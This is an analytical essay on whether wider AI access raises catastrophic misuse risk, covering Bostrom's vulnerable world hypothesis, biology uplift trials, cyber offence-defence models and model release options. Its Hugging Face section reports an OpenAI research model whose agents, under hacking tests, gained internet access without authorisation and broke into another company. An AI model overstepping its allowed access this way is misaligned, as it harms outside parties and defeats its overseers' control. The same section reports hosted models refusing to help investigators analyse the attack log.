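The formula also assumes that no attacker gets caught in time. If the police stop nine attackers in ten, the risk from a million people falls to 9.5 per cent. To reduce it to 0.1 per cent, they would have to stop 999 in 1,000.

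The risk also depends on whether people's chances of attacking are independent. Nobody knows the value of p, and it may be zero for everyone or high for everyone. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the risk of at least one attack from a million people is 43 per cent instead of 63. People also influence one another. If one attack inspires imitators, the chance of a first attack stays the same, but more attacks are likely to follow it.

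| Assumption | Yearly risk from 1,000 people | Yearly risk from 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts with probability one in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| Only one attempt in 100 would work | 0.001% | 1% |
| Police stop nine attempts in ten | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Probability is either zero or two in a million | 0.1% | 43% |
| Each acts with probability one in 100,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured these quantities, so we can't use the formula to calculate how large the risk is. But it does imply that if a thousand times as many people gain a dangerous ability, something else, such as policing, must improve a thousandfold to keep the risk the same.

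### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2000, Joy had made the same argument without the formula, calling the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the new technologies worse than bombs, because a bomb explodes only once but an engineered organism can multiply. He gave the example of Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whose home-made bombs killed three Americans over 17 years, and wrote that we are lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist.

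*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed every physics department, students would have wondered why, and some would have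 worked it out. Banning glass and batteries would have meant searching every home. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed anyway, by extortionists, people seeking revenge and some who just wanted to see what would happen.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, roughly that of the world today, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent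 of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to make than a bomb built from a battery and some glass. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a disease that killed billions.

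Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. This is a share of the population, so it implies a lower risk than a yearly rate of one in a million would in the formula above. If one person in a million would act at some point during 50 years of adult life, p is one in 50 million, and a million capable people would create a yearly risk of about 2 per cent.

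He doubts that reducing the number of such people would help much. He estimates that halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000, the chance of that is about 6 per cent.

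Bostrom therefore considers much more drastic remedies. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, who can then send the police. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He also argues for a form of global governance that could compel every state to take part, because a fatal attack could begin in any state that refused.

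He does not say the world should build this system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, political progress might end for good. But he points out that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. One option he discusses is building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

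Wide access is only one of the dangers he describes. In another scenario, only a few powerful states have a devastating weapon, but each has a strong reason to strike first. Keeping the technology from the public does not reduce this danger if rival governments still have it.

### Objections to Bostrom's remedies

Several critics focus on the dangers of the remedies. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that Bostrom's reasoning leads to global surveillance, and that measures taken to protect "humanity" may serve whoever speaks for it. They fear "the practices of a global security elite" acting within the existing international hierarchy. This objection matters especially for the poor, who have little influence over that hierarchy. A government that could watch everyone all the time would have far more power over poor people than an AI company has over its customers.

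In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule can increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance stopped nine attackers in ten but drove ten times as many people to attack, the risk would be the same as before. A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect, but Bostrom's case for policing depends on the effect being small. Ćirković also thinks researchers should map which technologies are likely to be dangerous before anyone develops them, instead of treating invention as a blind draw from an urn.

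*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a tentative forum post, rejects worldwide surveillance for now, partly because it could make a totalitarian government permanent. A commenter on another forum essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, replied that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself and doesn't present his plan as a cure for everything.

These objections are good reasons not to build the Panopticon, but the world may still be unsafe without it. Bostrom also lists narrower measures for biology, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. These measures would intrude on far fewer people, though they would fail against a weapon made from ingredients that everyone already has.

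### When one developer's mistake is enough

The most optimistic developer may determine how many people gain a dangerous ability. Suppose five developers each have a model too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent. One release is enough to spread the ability, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

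In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world, but each person's estimate of an action's value contains a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action is good. With five people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent.

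One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their information, demanding stronger evidence when more people could act, or holding a vote. In the example of the five developers, a majority vote would lead to the wrong decision only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of this is less than 1 per cent.

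But AI developers' errors are probably not independent, since they use similar tests and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would be 10 per cent, whether they voted or not. Competition for customers and investors could also make each developer more likely to release a dangerous model than the example assumes.

The curse can also block good decisions. If a safe and useful model needed approval from five regulators, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the public would lose it 41 per cent of the time. A poor country could then lose a tool that would have helped its clinics.

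Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own proposal. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted when most of their contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. A vote among the officials who could have leaked them would probably have gone against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes more easily than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their admission about history against the proposal.

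Neither side has counted the cases, but a good average record would not settle the question for a technology that could kill millions, because one release that led to a pandemic would outweigh a hundred useful leaks. The historical objection is stronger for most releases, where the possible harm is much smaller.

### How much AI adds to biological risk

In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI did not make novices significantly more likely to complete the main tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone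 or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For instance, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

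Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. If the same factor applied to real attacks, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would become 0.14 per cent, or 0.26 per cent at the top of the range.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had designed it on the assumption that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, concludes from the participants' partial progress that AI could give novices some help.

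Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping cells free of contamination more easily by watching than by reading. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. But models have become much more capable since mid-2025, and a determined attacker might work longer than eight weeks or have more training.

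AI seems to help more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. If so, a trial of novices could miss much of the danger. A biology graduate may lack only a few of the skills needed to make a weapon, so advice that still leaves a novice far from making one could be enough for the graduate.

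Developers' own tests have been more worrying than the laboratory trial. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that in August 2025 an open-weight model from OpenAI scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about solving practical problems in biology. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how well human experts would do. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

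The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers took the possibility seriously, but failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, developers will keep reporting that they can't rule out a danger even when a model poses none.

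In a more recent test, before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material help. This conclusion is too confident because, according to the report, the sample was small and one participant's result was an outlier. The participants also only wrote plans, so the test could not show whether the plans would work. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

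The comparison was meant to help measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. If Kimi K3 is already public and helps an attacker as much as Beam would, releasing Beam may add little risk. But developers could each compare their model with the last one released and find only a small increase. If ten successive releases each raised the chance of a successful attack by 10 per cent, that chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

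### Whether motive and skill are too scarce

Sceptics reply that catastrophic misuse has been rare because few people want to commit it, and few of those have the practical skill. An AI model that gives good advice does not change either fact by itself. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the point about skill, since 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks despite having a laboratory and unlimited attempts.

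An attacker needs complements just as a clinic or a farmer does. Zhang lists six things that limit what attackers can do: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten has enough of each, independently of the others. Then only one in a million has all six. If AI supplied the skill and the knowledge to everyone, one in 10,000 would have the other four. Capable attackers would be a hundred times more common, but still rare.

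A well-funded group that lacks only expertise may therefore gain a great deal from AI, while most would-be terrorists, like most poor farmers, lack too many other things to gain much. But the six things often come together, since an organisation with money can also buy equipment and wait. The calculation above therefore probably understates how many attackers AI could make capable.

Everyday dangers give some evidence of how many people want to kill. Almost anyone who can drive could use a car to kill strangers, but very few do. If a billion people can drive and ten do this each year, the yearly probability is one in 100 million per driver. At that rate, a million people able to cause a catastrophe would create a yearly risk of 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Even fewer people might want to kill millions. But some who want to cause a catastrophe may see no point in a smaller attack, so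 the comparison could also understate the risk.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have a 61 per cent chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe. The record so far also dates from before many people had access to capable AI, so we can learn little from it about the risk once the necessary knowledge is easy to get.

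Some groups have had both the motive and the money. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. The sceptics can cite this failure as evidence that a lack of practical skill is a serious obstacle even for a rich organisation, but it is also a reason to worry about a technology that might supply that skill.

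If scarce skill has kept people safe, the danger of spreading that skill depends on whether anything else would stop an attacker. At an online public meeting described in Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026), Brian von Herzen, who favours decentralised AI, pointed out that many graduate students understand the physics of a nuclear bomb but nobody builds one at home. He wanted safeguards on synthetic biology instead of restrictions on AI models. The moderator, Metta Spencer, answered with Joy's point about scarce nuclear material and added that nothing similar limits a model whose weights are public.

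Spencer is right about the weights, but a biological attack also needs physical materials and equipment, so von Herzen's proposal could still work. Suppliers can check who is ordering DNA, for example, whatever the customer has learned from an AI model. Automated laboratories could weaken this protection by doing work that once required trained people, unless their operators also check what customers ask them to make.

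## Whether equal access favours defenders or attackers

An AI model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers can also help the hospital keep him out. The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. If it favours defenders, spreading a dangerous skill could make the world safer, because fewer attacks would succeed even though more people could attempt them.

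Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had superhuman skill at computer security, that person could probably break into almost any system. But if everyone had it, he argues, all systems would be safer than they are today, because AI would help "harden and update every system". He adds that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can look for its flaws. Because his claim covers all systems, it has to be true of a rural clinic's old computer as well as a bank's.

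### What each side gains from dangerous knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publishing dangerous research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication does little for attackers who can't use the knowledge, or who would soon have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another. It most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. For example, a spy agency that already knows how to break into a phone network would gain little from a paper explaining how, and an amateur may not understand it, but a criminal gang with a few good programmers may learn a lot.

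Defenders likewise gain little from knowledge that they already have or can't use. They also need a fix to exist and to reach everyone who is exposed. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks and send out the patch automatically. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, there was no cheap remedy, and owners would have had to replace their locks by hand. Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is almost useless to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

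"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, because AI is often used to exploit how people behave. Criminals had already used it to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This works because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that nobody can patch as they would software. A program that detects fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real voices.

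Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, when AI models could do little to repair software. A paper describing an attack gives defenders only information, but a model that finds a flaw may also be able to write the patch. Their conclusion therefore holds up better for fraud than for software.

### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Even for software, better tools on both sides do not always help the same side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a race to find flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random, the attacker can expect to be able to use

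A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, leaving nine that the attacker can use. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker can use 25. If each side finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if both find every flaw, it falls to zero. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side can find half of the flaws, and help the defender after that.

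Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line where an attacker can concentrate, but a large enough army can cover the whole front. Defenders don't always catch up, however. An interceptor stops one missile at most, whereas a patched flaw stays patched. If a ship's interceptors stop 80 per cent of incoming missiles, two out of ten get through, and if both sides fire ten times as many, 20 out of 100 do.

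This supports Zuckerberg's claim in the long run, since superhuman tools might find almost every flaw. Equal access could also help defenders sooner. If the model leads both sides to the same 50 flaws, the defender can patch all of them and leave the attacker with none. But programmers keep adding flaws with new code, and defenders have to find them faster than they appear. An attacker may also need only one flaw to get in, in which case having nine left is almost as good as having 25.

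The model also assumes that defenders patch every flaw as soon as they find it. Suppose instead that a software company writes the patches, but a clinic installs only half of them in time. An attacker can then use half of the flaws that both sides have found, and all the flaws that only he has found.

| Flaws each side finds (out of 100) | Usable flaws where staff install every patch in time | Usable flaws where staff install half of the patches in time |
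|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

As tools improve, an organisation that installs every patch eventually becomes safe, but the clinic becomes less safe with each improvement. On these assumptions, better tools never come to favour an organisation over its attackers unless it installs more than half of the patches in time. Zuckerberg's claim could therefore be true of a bank and false of a clinic that runs the same software.

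### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

Before a patch protects a hospital, someone has to find the flaw and write the patch, the software company has to check and release it, and the hospital has to install it. Attackers have to choose a target, get in, keep their access and avoid being caught. As Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, tests of AI models measure only the first step of either process.

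AI may speed up attackers more than defenders. Suppose a company announces a flaw in its software and releases the patch on the same day. Attackers need 20 days to turn the announcement into a working attack, and a hospital needs 14 days to test and install the patch, so it finishes with six days to spare. AI then cuts the attackers' time to two days but the hospital's only to ten, because staff still have to check that the patch doesn't disrupt patients' records and wait for a quiet night to restart the machines. The hospital is now exposed for eight days, even though it installs the patch sooner than before.

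The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described a similar trend, warning that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had fallen to days and that AI could cut it to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Many take far longer. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's review of 2026, reports that even intruders linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. The NCSC saw AI used in real attacks, but not to enable a new kind of attack.

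Governments are trying to help defenders work faster. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used AI to look for flaws in the government's public code. It warns that a model's high test score does not necessarily lead to anyone finding and fixing real flaws. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement includes no information on how quickly anyone has fixed the flaws.

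Zuckerberg expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which would mean proving that a program does only what it should. This would remove many flaws before attackers could use them and leave hospitals with fewer patches to install. The NCSC also sees preventing flaws as the long-term answer, according to techUK. But old equipment would still run old code, and attackers could still get an employee's password by phoning her and imitating her manager's voice.

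### Why diseases are harder to patch

The closest thing to a software patch for a new virus is a vaccine, which takes far longer to reach people and may never be found. Scientists have been trying to make one for HIV since the 1980s. Covid-19 vaccines came much faster. The American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. By then the disease had killed well over a million people.

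Since the design took only two days, an AI model that did it in an hour would have saved almost no time. Most of the delay came from testing the vaccine on people, and manufacturing and delivering it added more. AI might shorten some of these stages, but a nurse still has to inject each person, whereas a software company can update millions of computers overnight. An engineered virus, as Joy warned, would multiply by itself. So attackers may gain more from AI even if it helps them and vaccine designers equally.

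To keep people safe, Zuckerberg would combine universal access to biological skill with tighter control of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and faster approval of new treatments. He also argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it, and that society should adjust if harmful cases appear. Waiting for cases is reasonable when each one does little harm, but it is a poor strategy against a pandemic, because the first case could kill millions.

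### A test without defenders

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested how well AI models can attack a network that nobody is actively defending. Its hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of it without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026.

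The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. An attacker could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but open-weight models have been some months behind on such tasks. The network had automatic protection software, but neither people nor AI agents were watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one of Windows's built-in protections was off, and that the network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

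Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. An organisation with old software and nobody watching for intruders is more like the test conditions than a large bank is.

The test shows how quickly AI models are getting better at attacking, but not which side would gain more from equal access, because no defender had a model. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A company could spend the same amount to find the ways into its own network before a criminal does. It would then have to close them, and the test did not measure how long that would take or what it would cost. A fairer test of Zuckerberg's claim would give both sides the same model and give the defender the equipment and staff of an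 ordinary organisation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, the attacker and the defender both used AI during an intrusion at Hugging Face, whose website people use to share AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that the company's systems processed. Over a weekend, the agent took many thousands of actions, collected credentials and moved between internal systems. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. Fortune (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first of its kind outside a laboratory.

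Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent it was. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its own AI was responsible, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI's later investigation, summarised by Commey, found that the main model involved was IM1, a research model used only inside the company. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards when agents worked together without authorisation, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

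Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion by connecting several unusual signals. The security team first tried to use leading hosted models to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. But the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later account, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

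The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. With its help they reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

Zuckerberg cites this incident in favour of open models, saying that companies such as Hugging Face have relied on them to patch vulnerabilities. But Hugging Face says that GLM 5.2 analysed the attack, and does not credit the model with finding or fixing the original flaw. The agent had already got in by then, so the open model helped the company recover but did not prevent the intrusion.

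The incident shows that safeguards can hinder a defender while doing nothing to stop an attacker who isn't subject to them, but not how often this happens. Commey notes that nobody compared GLM 5.2 with other models on the same log or measured how often hosted models refuse such requests, so we do not know how much difference GLM 5.2 made. Keeping IM1 inside OpenAI did not prevent the intrusion, which began there, and publishing more models would not necessarily have prevented it either.

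Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organisations to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack. An AI company with its own computers and security team can do that, but a village clinic might never have noticed the intrusion. Commey suggests that providers let identified investigators use hosted models in an emergency mode. This could help organisations that cannot run a large model themselves, as long as attackers can't pose as investigators.

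### Drones in Ukraine

A new weapon may help the weaker side only until the stronger side gets it too. Commey uses the example of cheap drones in Ukraine, which made reconnaissance and precise strikes much more widely available. US Army analysts have described how the drones helped Ukraine defend itself against a larger and better-equipped opponent. Ukraine's early advantage shrank once Russia was using them as well. Later Army studies emphasised the spread of drones to both sides more than any lasting benefit to the weaker one.

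Cheap drones can also force the other side into expensive defence. If a drone costs $1,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $50,000, an attack with 100 drones costs the attacker $100,000 and the defender $5 million to stop them all. Ukraine and Russia can each impose such costs on the other, but the richer country can keep it up for longer. Commey cites a study by Ifri, a French research institute, that describes this exchange as unfavourable to defenders.

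This fits Orwell's condition that a simple weapon favours the weak only while there is no answer to it. Ukraine may still be better off than if neither side had drones, since it began the war with far fewer tanks and aircraft, but the loss of its early lead is not evidence for or against this. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because drones need factories, supply lines and trained operators, while people can copy an AI model anywhere. Both the weaker side and its opponents could therefore catch up faster with AI than with drones.

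### Who has the weakest defences

The people with most to gain from cheap technology are often the worst protected against its misuse. According to techUK, the NCSC expects well-funded organisations in Britain to benefit most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and few resources fall behind and become more attractive targets. The gap between countries is probably wider. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Attackers can work from anywhere, so a hospital where nobody uses AI may still have to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks.

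Bangladesh's central bank had weak defences long before criminals had capable AI. In February 2016, thieves used its systems to order transfers of almost $1 billion from its account in New York, and got away with $81 million. A police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall, a basic barrier against intruders, and had connected its computers with second-hand equipment that cost $10. The bank could have afforded better protection, so a lack of money was not the only problem. Staff might have learned about the missing firewall by using a free AI model, but someone at the bank would still have had to install one.

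Fraud can also do more damage to people who have less. Losing $20 to a caller with a faked voice takes ten days' income from someone who lives on $2 a day, but a fifth of a day's income from someone who earns $100 a day. M-Pesa and similar services have given millions of poor people a safer way to keep money, but they also let a thief in another city defraud them. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, estimated in 2024 that scams cost Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa more than 3 per cent of their national income, although victims in the United States lost the most per person. These estimates come from surveys and may be far from the true figures.

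In a pandemic, poor countries tend to get the remedy last. At the start of 2022, about a year after Covid-19 vaccines became available, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries. The World Health Organization estimated that there were 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Lower-middle-income countries, which include India and have a little over two-fifths of the world's people, had about 53 per cent of these deaths. Low-income countries had only 4 per cent, less than their share of the population. The estimates are least certain for these countries because many deaths there go unrecorded, but their share is also low partly because their people are young. An engineered disease that killed young people as easily as old ones would take away this protection.

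AI could also narrow the gap in defences, since its advice is most useful where experts are scarce. But a small bank would still need someone with the time and authority to act on it.

The defences that help poor people most may be those that require no action from them. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a fix is easier to spread when someone can make it centrally, as when a company changes its website's code. A mobile money company that delays suspicious transfers can protect a customer who has never heard of faked voices, and a DNA supplier that checks its orders can protect people in countries with no vaccine factories. A clinic that keeps its records on a hosted service gets a patch as soon as the provider installs it, even if the clinic has no technical staff. However, the clinic also becomes more dependent on the provider.

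## Open release and restricted access to powerful AI models

A developer can keep a model to itself, release its weights publicly or choose something in between, and it can loosen access later. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can close a model again once its weights are public.

### Six ways to release a model

| Option | Who can use the model | What the provider can monitor or withdraw | Cost to a clinic or ministry in a poor country |
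|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Everything | Nothing to pay, but no access |
| Approved users only | Organisations that the developer selects | All use, and each user's access | Staff time to apply and to act on the results; few clinics would qualify |
| Public hosted access | Anyone with an internet connection and, for the best models, a way to pay | All use; the provider can ban a user or switch off the model | A small monthly bill |
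| Defender-first window | Selected defenders at first, the public later | All use until the window ends | A wait, then the cost of whatever access follows |
| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone with a suitable computer | Nothing on other people's computers | Free to download, but the largest models are expensive to run |
| Open weights without safeguards | Anyone with a suitable computer | Nothing on other people's computers | The same, with more risk of harmful answers |

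A model can affect poor people even if its developer never releases it, since the developer might use it to design a malaria drug, for example. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and its developer can still lose control of it, as OpenAI did when its research model broke into Hugging Face.

Limiting access to approved users works best when a few organisations can act for everyone else. If a browser company uses a model to find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A model that helps diagnose patients is different, because each clinic has to use it on its own patients.

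Public hosted access is usually the cheapest way for a small clinic to use a powerful model. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* puts the price of the Chinese company's hosted service at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, about half what some American competitors charge. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. A clinic that asked 1,000 questions a month, each with 2,000 tokens of patient notes and a 1,000-token answer, would pay $6 for input and $15 for output, or $21 in total. Hard cases would cost more, because providers usually charge for the text a model writes while it reasons.

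In August 2026, Z.ai gave defenders early access to GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that helped Hugging Face investigate the intrusion into its systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company at first let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk. A bank with a large security team might learn something useful in two weeks, but few organisations could repair much of their software in that time.

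A developer that publishes weights can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and attach a licence that forbids some uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that licences are very effective, because developers can rarely enforce them. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

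Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them, about 4 per cent, for each token. This saves much computation but no memory, because the next token may need different weights. At half a byte each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips, puts the real figure at about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a good laptop. No single chip can hold that much, so K3 must run on several linked servers.

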